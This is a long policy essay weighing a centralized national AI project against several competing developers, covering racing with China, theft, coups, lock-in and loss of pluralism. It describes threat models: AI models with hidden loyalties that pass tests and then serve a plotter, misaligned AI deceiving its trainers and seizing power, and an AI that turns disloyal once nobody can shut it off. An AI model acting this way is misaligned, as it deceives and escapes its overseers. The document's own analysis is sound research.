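Even without a race, five careful developers could be more dangerous than one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some step that affects everybody. The step goes ahead if even the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, so it goes ahead too often. If each of N actors independently has a chance p of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one does is

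1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor has a 5% chance of making the mistake (p = 5%), the chance that at least one of five makes it is 22.6%.

The formula suits a decision such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies, but it is much less suited to a product that the company can withdraw. It also assumes that the companies' mistakes are independent. AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers and test their models in similar ways, so they will often make the same mistakes, and the true figure for five companies is probably between 5% and 22.6%. A merger could also change p. If secrecy and political pressure raised a single project's error rate above 22.6%, five separate companies would be safer.

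By the same arithmetic, many developers are more likely than one to notice a danger. If each of five has an even chance of spotting a flaw in a widely used training method, the chance that at least one spots it is 97%, compared with 50% for a single project. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people defer more to the group when any member could act alone, but this would also discourage a researcher from revealing a hazard that everyone else would rather keep quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

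### The race with China

A national project in the United States would end the race among American companies, but the race with China would continue. It might even get worse, because a government programme to build superintelligence looks much more like a weapons programme than a few companies selling subscriptions do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project intended to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

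*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the most developed version of this argument. It borrows two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect racing to be disastrous.

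If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack data centres in the United States before the American project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. It would not do so if it did not know what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide its progress, but that would be hard for a project that needs so much power and so many chips and researchers. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. China could keep up by stealing the research, and preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

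Loss of control also looks more likely on these assumptions. The technology would have to improve extremely fast to overpower every military and every other AI system at once, which would leave less time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.

Advocates of racing may accept all of this and still think that the United States has to race because China will do so regardless. They see a prisoner's dilemma, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates with numbers before rejecting it. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

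Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which a government does better by holding back than by racing if its rival holds back. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

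The disagreement is partly about how bad a race would be even for the winner, and partly about whether each side could check what the other was doing. A secret national project would make checking harder. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might rationally race if it put the chance of losing control of the AI at 10% and the chance that China would otherwise build it at 20%. They want inspections to lower the chance that China builds it.

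The argument applies fully only to people who expect a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Someone who agrees with him has less reason to race and less reason to fear an attack. Others might want a single project for different reasons, such as ending domestic competition so that the United States can slow down. The government would still have to convince China that slowing down was the project's purpose.

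### How much time a lead buys

The usual reply is that a project with a big lead could use some of it to work on safety. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. By that estimate, the United States would have about a year for safety work whether it had one laboratory or several.

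In Gan's example, the common rule lowers the risk to 6% by stretching an 18-month transition to 69 months. If the rule can add only 12 months, it lowers the risk to 47% at best. The AI Futures Project arrives at a similar figure, around 40%, for a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk at each of three companies and the government caps it. The two figures aren't independent, since Gan built the 40% into his model, but both describe a cut of roughly 30 points with all three companies still in place. A supporter of a single project would have to show what merging them would add.

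Centralization might lower the risk somewhat. The merged project could use all the companies' chips, as in the scenario where the US president pools them, and lengthen the lead over China. It could also shift quickly from capabilities to safety without negotiating with competitors, which antitrust law may constrain. But it might not make that shift, because a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to explain why capabilities work had paused. On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a longer lead also brings risk, because one long enough to allow a proper safety effort is also long enough to convince China that it is going to lose.

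Better security would lengthen the lead too. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they sprint to superhuman AI, China could steal it almost immediately. Going slower while improving security might leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters.

### When competition raises standards

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, because competing companies can win customers with reliable systems and legal liability makes accidents expensive. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to moving cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. The AI Futures Project thinks a "race to the top" is possible if companies trust the same outside risk assessments, since each could slow down a little and see whether the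 others followed. It adds that this arrangement would be very fragile, because one defector could restart the race.

It is hard to say how much one company can achieve by setting a good example. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. That is sizeable for something a company can do alone, and nearly as much as Gan gets from removing a competitor. The effect depends on the size of the commercial prize. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

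Competition on safety probably works best for failures that customers can see. Buyers notice when an assistant deletes their files, but they can't easily compare how likely each company's internal models are to escape control next year. Reducing that risk therefore gains a company few sales and may delay it by months.

### Theft and misuse

A single project would have fewer buildings to guard and more money for each. The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to theft. If three companies have equally good models and a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing from each, it gets at least one model 49% of the time. If the three merged, the service would concentrate on one target and the prize would be bigger, but its chance of success would have to rise from 20% to above 49% before the merger increased the risk of theft.

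That calculation slightly overstates the merger's benefit. Thefts from different companies aren't independent if the same spies use the same methods. Stealing from the second- or third-best company also yields a weaker model than stealing from a project that combines everyone's best ideas. Katzke and Futerman note that spies got key information out of the original Manhattan Project, and that strict isolation and surveillance could drive talented people away. Concentrating everything for security would also leave the programme vulnerable to a single military strike.

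The risk of a leak may depend more on how many people know a secret than on how many organizations hold it. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) mostly favour decentralization in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, but they concede that if a large group had to vote on whether to develop a dangerous technique, any voter could leak it. A national project with tens of thousands of staff and contractors could leak more than a company in which 50 people have access to the weights.

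With fewer developers, criminals and terrorists should also have fewer chances to get hold of a dangerous model, at least from the countries that take part. But several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and an American monopoly wouldn't stop them. The gain would last about as long as those companies took to catch up, unless they stopped publishing.

### Two attempts to limit access

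In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

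The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched one for general use on June 9 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Defenders got a head start but have been slow to use it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. More fixes will presumably follow, but a longer restriction would have helped only as fast as maintainers could write and install them.

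Glasswing centralized the use of a model without reducing the number of developers, and no government ordered it. It is evidence that a leading company can choose to give access in stages when it is far enough ahead, but weaker evidence about what happens when several companies have the same ability, because then the least cautious one decides how long the head start lasts.

The cryptography dispute at the end of 2026 is closer to that situation. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency then asked them to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarized in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies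 did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

There is a good case for some secrecy. Much of the world's banking and communication relies on a few encryption methods, and replacing one takes years, so one careless publication could do irreversible harm. But the agency's request would also slow the search for weaknesses and put a spy agency close to any that were found. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If two companies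 could find these weaknesses, others probably can, and a pause that binds only American companies would then delay the people designing replacements without delaying a foreign attacker.

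## The cost of entrenched control

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers willing to shoot, officials who carry out orders, and enough people who work and pay taxes. Any of them can refuse. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls the officials who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate democracy's "quiet sentinels". Advanced AI could do the work of all these people, and whoever controlled it would no longer need their consent. The entrenchment probability, q, is mostly the chance that somebody reaches that position and keeps it.

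A dictator's most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, since the general who wins wars is the one best placed to stage a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that dictators have therefore usually hired for loyalty and put up with a state that governs badly. AI would let them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them altogether. Replacement is the bigger change, because a leader who could staff a very large operation with AI would not have to convince anyone that it was a good idea. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

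Democracies rely on human cooperation too. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* treats a coup as a coordination problem: the plotters succeed only if enough soldiers and officials go along. Legitimacy, professional norms and the number of offices that can block a decision all make this harder, but only while the plotters need many people. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record comes from a time when plotters needed many people, so it is weaker evidence of how safe democracies would be if that changed.

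AI may also serve dictators less well than they hope. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem story about a king who has himself wired into every corner of his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. His own dreams then conspire against him. A dictator who replaced every official with AI would take a similar risk, because his regime would last only as long as the AI did what he wanted.

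### Three ways to get an obedient AI workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, is the best-known account of how people might use AI to seize power. They worry about heads of state, military officials and AI company executives, and they identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A single project would affect each risk factor differently.

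A leader can openly make AI systems loyal to them. A president might order that military and civil-service AI follow the president's instructions, and present this as the ordinary chain of command. The systems would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. A national project raises this risk because the same executive branch would build the systems, write their instructions and deploy them. If separate companies build them, the president has to find one that will train such a model, and its staff may object or tell the press. This protection is limited, because the president needs only one willing company. A project run jointly by several governments would probably lower the risk, provided that no member could retrain its own copies.

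A hidden loyalty is harder to arrange and harder to stop. Someone with access to training makes a model that behaves normally in tests but serves that person at a critical moment. If the model then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, so systems that the army buys years later might still carry it. 80,000 Hours illustrates something similar with an invented company, Apex AI. In the scenario, the US government merges all American AI development into "Project Fortress" to stay ahead of China, and puts a council of officials and executives in charge. Apex has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex's systems end up drafting most of the proposals and evaluating the options, and its executives get what they want without seizing power.

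Whether a single project makes hidden loyalties more dangerous depends on how many compromised systems a plotter needs. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of producing models with a hidden loyalty that nobody catches. With three independent developers, there is a 14.3% chance that at least one is compromised but only a 0.7% chance that at least two are. With a single project, there is a 5% chance that every advanced system in the country is compromised. Merging the three is therefore safer if one compromised developer is enough for a coup, but about seven times as dangerous if the plotter needs two. Better security might reduce the single project's risk from 5% to 2%, which is still nearly three times 0.7%. The case for several developers is strong only if the government buys from several and uses their models to check one another, because the existence of two other developers does little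 to protect an army that runs on one company's AI.

A single project most clearly raises the third risk factor, exclusive access. If only one group had access to superhuman skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, it could plan a coup that nobody else could detect or resist. Under a single project, a court, legislature or opposition party has only the AI that the project chooses to give it, whereas with several developers it can consult AI about as good as the government's.

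But a company could get exclusive access without any government's help. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top American companies have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could mean a huge difference in ability. The leader might then have systems that neither governments nor other companies' AI could defend against, and the police and the army would have to rely on that one company for protection. The faster progress is, the less exclusivity a single project adds, because competition would have produced a monopoly anyway.

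Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but notes that a tighter race leaves less slack for making the AI safe. This is the simplest form of the conflict between c and q. Her preferred remedies, such as requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, are meant to share access without keeping the race close.

### Where the 23% comes from

The 23% in the worked example is nonplus's estimate, published through Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, of the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of this risk involves presidents and other national leaders. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a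 democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by company heads add up to only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a government would probably notice a company growing dangerously strong and could still step in.

These numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so nonplus is right to give wide ranges. Breaking a question into steps helps readers find the step they disagree with, but it doesn't make the answer much more reliable. If a route needs three things to happen, and their chances are guessed at 30%, 40% and 50%, the route has a 6% chance. Someone who thinks each guess should be 1.5 times as high gets 20%.

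The figure differs slightly from q because q covers every future without a catastrophe, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 80% of the futures that avoid catastrophe, and entrenched control is negligible in the rest, the estimate falls from 23% to about 18%. The estimate also excludes some cases that would raise it, such as a junta of 200 people, which would be entrenched control by most people's standards. Neither correction is large compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

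The cost of a centralizing policy depends on which routes it would change. In the illustrative table below, only the 23% total and the 8% for company heads come from nonplus. The other numbers are invented.

| Route | Several companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| An elected leader teams up with the leading developer | 6% | 13% | 5% |
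| Heads of companies, or of the project, act alone | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Other routes | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 23% | 25% | 18% |

A national project would bring the company heads under closer government supervision and might make it harder for an autocracy to steal the technology. But a president who wanted to become an autocrat would no longer need to win over a private company. In the table, the probability of this route, a partnership between the elected leader and the developer, more than doubles, yet q rises by only 2 points because the other routes become less likely. For q to reach the 35% in the worked example, the probability of the partnership route would have to rise to 23%, nearly four times its starting level. Anyone who thinks a national project would be that dangerous should be able to explain why the president couldn't get nearly as much out of a friendly company.

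A company has shareholders, customers and staff who can leave for a competitor, and a classified project has none of these. The president can also replace the head of a government project much more easily than the head of a company. Whether these differences justify doubling or quadrupling the figure for this route is another gut estimate.

An allied project does better in the table because a leader who wanted to misuse it would need other governments to agree or ignore it. This assumes the partners can stop the country that hosts the data centres. If they can only observe, the allied project is effectively a national one and should use the middle column's numbers. A global project that included China would largely remove the race between rivals in the first route, but it would give an autocracy a share of control over the world's only frontier AI.

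### Why such rule might not end

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, because the army or the public stops obeying, or because another state defeats them. A ruler with an AI workforce would not need the obedience of human soldiers and workers, as long as the AI stayed loyal. A lead large enough to take over the world would remove the threat from other states. The remaining threats to the regime would be the ruler's death and the tendency of any institution to drift away from what its founders wanted.

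*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and each generation reads the founding documents differently. Computers can store a goal with error-correcting codes, which make accidental changes extremely rare. An institution run by AI could keep many copies of the goal in different places, compare them regularly, and reset any system that had begun to stray. On questions the founders had never considered, it could consult an AI that thoroughly understood what they wanted. Succession would stop being a problem, because the same mind could stay in office or be restored from a copy.

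This argument is about what is possible, and it holds only under certain conditions. The institution needs enough economic and military power that nobody can overthrow it from outside, and its builders must know how to give AI the goals they intend. The founders must also want to fix their goals forever, though many would presumably prefer to be able to change their minds. A group of 25 might fall out before agreeing on what to preserve. The same technology could equally protect a constitution that guarantees free elections, so it doesn't by itself favour dictators, but it makes it matter more who is in charge when it becomes available.

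The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession was the weak point of twentieth-century totalitarianism. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, as did China after Mao died, because their new leaders were less zealous. Free countries abroad also mattered because they showed people under totalitarian rule that something better was possible.

Succession makes it hard for a regime to last, as a rough calculation shows. A regime that changes rulers every 25 years goes through 40 successions in a thousand years. If each one carries a 5% chance of bringing in a reformer who dismantles the system, the regime has only a 13% chance of lasting that long. A ruler who never has to be replaced avoids that risk, but even a 1% yearly chance of collapse from other causes would leave almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have at least an even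 chance, the regime would have to keep the yearly risk below about 0.07%. No human government has come close to that, which is why the argument that permanent rule is possible depends so heavily on AI.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. He thought that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could lead people to accept a world government and so bring about a worse disaster than the one they feared.

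Caplan's 5% and the 23% from nonplus are closer than they look. Caplan was estimating the chance of totalitarian rule from any cause, without assuming superintelligence, while 25 people who controlled the future might leave everyone else fairly free. Caplan's conditional figures are more useful here, because they imply that going from many countries to one multiplies the risk of totalitarian rule by 250. That should worry anyone who wants a single global laboratory. Such a laboratory isn't a world government, and its member states would keep their armies and courts, but if superintelligence brought an overwhelming military advantage, whoever captured the laboratory could create a world government.

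### Whether rule by a few people would be better than AI takeover

If we value an AI takeover at 0, a positive d means that rule by a few people would be better than losing control to AI. Most people seem to assume that d is positive. Davidson questioned this in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a set of rough notes from January 2025.

He observes that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while AI models at the time were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He grants that later models would get more training for economically useful work and proportionally less for being kind. Evolution and ordinary life often reward selfishness and cruelty, but developers choose what to reward in an AI and can watch its behavior much more closely than a person's. A person who overthrows a government to rule the world is also probably much more ruthless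 than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic.

The strongest reply is that, by the same reasoning about selection, an AI that takes over is not a typical AI either. It has deceived or overpowered the people who trained it, so their training failed, and the good behavior of today's chatbots is poor evidence about what it would want. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence of bad character in an AI. The disagreement is over whether a human selected for ruthlessness is worse than an AI selected for having escaped its training.

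A human dictator would at least have human tastes. Even a selfish one probably enjoys friendship and music, and might want other people to have them too. An AI could end up pursuing something nobody would recognize as valuable. A human ruler might also mellow, take advice or hand back power, although the technology that keeps goals from drifting would also preserve a bad ruler's goals.

The worth of a little generosity depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and the ruler spends 1% of it on everyone else. That 1% would be ten times today's world output, enough for all of humanity to live very comfortably. Someone who thinks a good future mainly means comfortable, secure lives could put d at 0.7 or higher. But someone who thinks twice the resources can create twice the value would count the same gift as about 0.01, and d would depend almost entirely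 on what the ruler did with the other 99%.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. If a dictator's values are mistaken in an important way, nobody else is in a position to correct them. On this view, d could be low even if the dictator meant well.

Because d is an average, a small chance of a sadistic ruler can also cancel out a much larger chance of a benevolent one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a benevolent ruler whose future is worth 0.8, a 60% chance of an indifferent one worth 0.1, and a 10% chance of a cruel one worth −1. Then d is 0.2, as in the worked example. If the cruel ruler's future is worth −3, perhaps because he deliberately creates suffering on a huge scale, d falls to zero. Davidson's argument is probably strongest when it rests on this risk of cruelty, since an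 AI with strange goals has no obvious reason to be cruel, while humans have often enjoyed cruelty for its own sake.

With c at 50% and q rising from 23% to 35%, the policy in the worked example would have to cut c by 12.4 points to break even if d were −0.2, compared with 6.7 points if d were 0.2. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* says human power concentration "doesn't seem obviously better" than AI power concentration, and invites anyone with a strong view either way to argue for it. *New 80k problem profile* records the complaint that most of the future's value is lost in both cases, so the distinction isn't very important. That amounts to setting d near zero, which is a reasonable default for people who think value keeps growing with resources, but much too low for people who care mainly about whether ordinary lives go well.

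A policy can change d as well as q, because it affects what kind of person ends up in charge. A coup selects for people willing to stage one. A lawful project whose head needed the legislature's approval might become permanent by accident, under someone who had never planned to rule. That future would still be a serious loss, but probably better than one under a successful plotter. Using a single d for every kind of entrenched control therefore biases the analysis against lawful centralization.

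### Power that is concentrating anyway

A supporter of a national project may reply that a few people will control the technology in any case. Anthropic's filing to go public, on October 26, 2026, is good evidence for this, because public shareholders get almost no control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

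Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record by proceeds. Herbst (2026) reports in *Fourteen to One* that after the first day of trading, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined net worth of the poorest third of American households. But most of the 5,300 have no more say over what Anthropic's models do than an outside shareholder has, so the value of their stakes doesn't show who makes those decisions.

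Although the seven founders and handful of trustees number fewer than 25 people, they don't have entrenched control, because they control one company rather than the future. Customers can buy from OpenAI or Google, courts can enforce the law, and Congress can regulate the company. The founders' vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. These limits all depend on a state that is stronger than the company, which is also nonplus's reason for keeping the company routes down at 8%.

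The share structure therefore supports a fairly high baseline for q, but a national project could still raise it. Three companies that each answer to a few people still have separate leaders, who have reasons to expose one another. Merging the companies under one president would combine their commercial power with the power of the state, which currently restrains them.

The objection is much stronger if Cotra is right about how fast the leader could pull away. There would then be no stable arrangement with several companies to preserve, only a choice between a monopoly under a company's founders and one under an elected government, which might well be safer. The speed of AI progress is therefore one of the most important inputs to q, and one reason two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same shareholder votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some solutions,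 such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only before AI progress accelerates. If so, a high baseline is partly a reason to make such agreements early.

### If AI takes over first

The formula already accounts for the objection that human dictators hardly matter if AI is going to take control from everyone. With d at 0.2, raising q by 12 percentage points lowers the expected value of the future by 0.077 if c is 20%, but by only 0.024 if c is 75%. People who expect a catastrophe are therefore right to worry less about entrenchment, but only in proportion to the chance of surviving, which is still 25% when c is 75%.

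There is also no strong reason to think that a misaligned AI would seize power before a small group used AI to do so. The map of research directions quotes Davidson's comparison of the two dangers. In both, people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for the group that controls it. Both require much the same capabilities. If anything, the people have a head start, because a president or chief executive already has legal authority, money and access to the systems, while a misaligned AI has to acquire them without anyone noticing.

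*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence slowly, without any coup by humans or AI. Governments and markets have served human interests because they needed human workers, taxpayers and consumers. As AI replaces them, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. Anyone who insists on keeping people involved loses out to competitors who don't, and as people lose economic power, they also lose influence over politics and culture.

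The effect of a single project on this process is ambiguous. Much of the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from competition, and a monopoly could keep people in charge even where AI was faster. But it would keep only its own people in charge, and everyone else would still have lost their economic leverage. A global monopoly could therefore prevent humanity as a whole from losing control to AI while leaving nearly everyone with no control at all. That would lower c and raise q.

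The two kinds of takeover could also happen in sequence. *New 80k problem profile* mentions the complaint that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking and would be hard to classify at the time. A leader might use AI to get rid of the generals, judges and officials who could have stopped him, then discover that the AI had never been loyal, when nobody was left who could switch it off. An attempt at entrenched control that ends this way belongs in c, so a national project that makes coups easier may undo some of the reduction in catastrophe risk it was created to achieve.

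## The cost of lost pluralism

Suppose a single project works as its supporters hope. Nobody stages a coup, the AI does what people ask of it, and the project's leaders obey the law and leave office on time. The future could still be worse than one with several developers. That shortfall is the pluralism loss, l, which has four parts:

- Researchers try fewer approaches.
- Fewer outsiders know enough to find the project's mistakes.
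- The public gets less access to AI, or access on worse terms.
- Fewer moral and political views shape the future.

An AI takeover still counts in c even if an untried technique would have prevented it. The term l covers less noticeable losses, such as a cure that nobody looked for, or a way of life that died out because the only available AI discouraged it.

### What parallel research is worth

If each approach to a problem has a 30% chance of working, three independent approaches give a 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% chance that at least one works. At RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson studied when the extra attempts are worth their cost. He found them most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system (Nelson 1959, *The Economics of Parallel R and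 D Efforts*).

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, explains the example Nelson used when he published the model in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. If any prototype reveals a good design, the Air Force finishes a good one.

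| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If time is worth $1 million a month, building three is best.

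Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is cheaper overall than building two at once only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer also finds that running more approaches is more worthwhile when success is more valuable and when each approach is less likely to work.

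Research on controlling superintelligence seems to fit that description, but it is less clear whether the prototypes are cheap. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* points out that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Few societies would therefore pay for ten full-scale attempts. But researchers can test many ideas on small models first, and Nelson thought parallel work made most sense at that stage.

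The 65.7% figure also depends on the approaches failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose all three rely on the same assumption about how AI systems learn, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each approach independently has a 60% chance of working; if it is wrong, none works. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 46.8%. If the approaches always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%, the same as with one team. Since AI companies tend to make the same mistakes, three of them are probably worth fewer than three independent approaches.

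One organization can also run several approaches. The United States initially backed five ways of producing material for the atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their ranking by how promising they looked changed several times. In December 1941 centrifuges were among the favourites, but by November 1942 they had proved intractable and the government had cancelled the plant.

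A single AI project could hedge in the same way, but its director would have to keep funding approaches he considered inferior. Soviet planners did the opposite when they gave up much of their own computer design to copy IBM. In an industry with several companies, a researcher who thinks everyone is wrong can look for another employer or investor.

### What happened when Bell had to share

The Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, is the best evidence that a monopoly can do excellent research. Its laboratories produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory. Bell is also the best evidence of what happens when a monopoly has to share its patents. In 1956 the US government settled an antitrust suit by making Bell license its existing patents free of charge, without breaking up the company. The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

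Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by matching Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had received as many citations before the lawsuit began in 1949. Inventors had to cite the patents they built on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The two groups were cited at nearly the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents were then cited more often, until the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

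In the first five years, the decree increased other companies' follow-on innovation by 17%. Start-ups and individual inventors increased theirs by 32%, and large, old companies by only about 6%.

None of the increase was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

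The government broke up Bell in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared telecommunications with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. Patenting rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but its number of important patents did not fall. The study also measured diversity directly, by counting how many of the patent office's narrow subcategories received at least one new patent in a year. That number rose by about 8.9%.

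The 1956 decree offers some support for a single AI project, because it suggests that a monopoly does less damage to other people's research if it shares its discoveries cheaply. But the decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. The same limit would be hard to impose on a project with AGI, which could do the work of almost any company. If the project competed with its own customers, much of the economy could end up like the telephone-equipment market, where free patents didn't help.

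### Critics who do not work for the project

Outside researchers find errors that insiders miss or would rather not publicize. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. Konwinski similarly argues that "Safety is error correction" and compares AI with medicine and aviation, which improved because people could openly challenge the accepted view.

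He gives the recent example of an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Many researchers objected that users weren't told, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The researchers could object because they knew about the policy and had no security clearance to lose. A national project could classify a similar policy, and people who would object might never hear of it.

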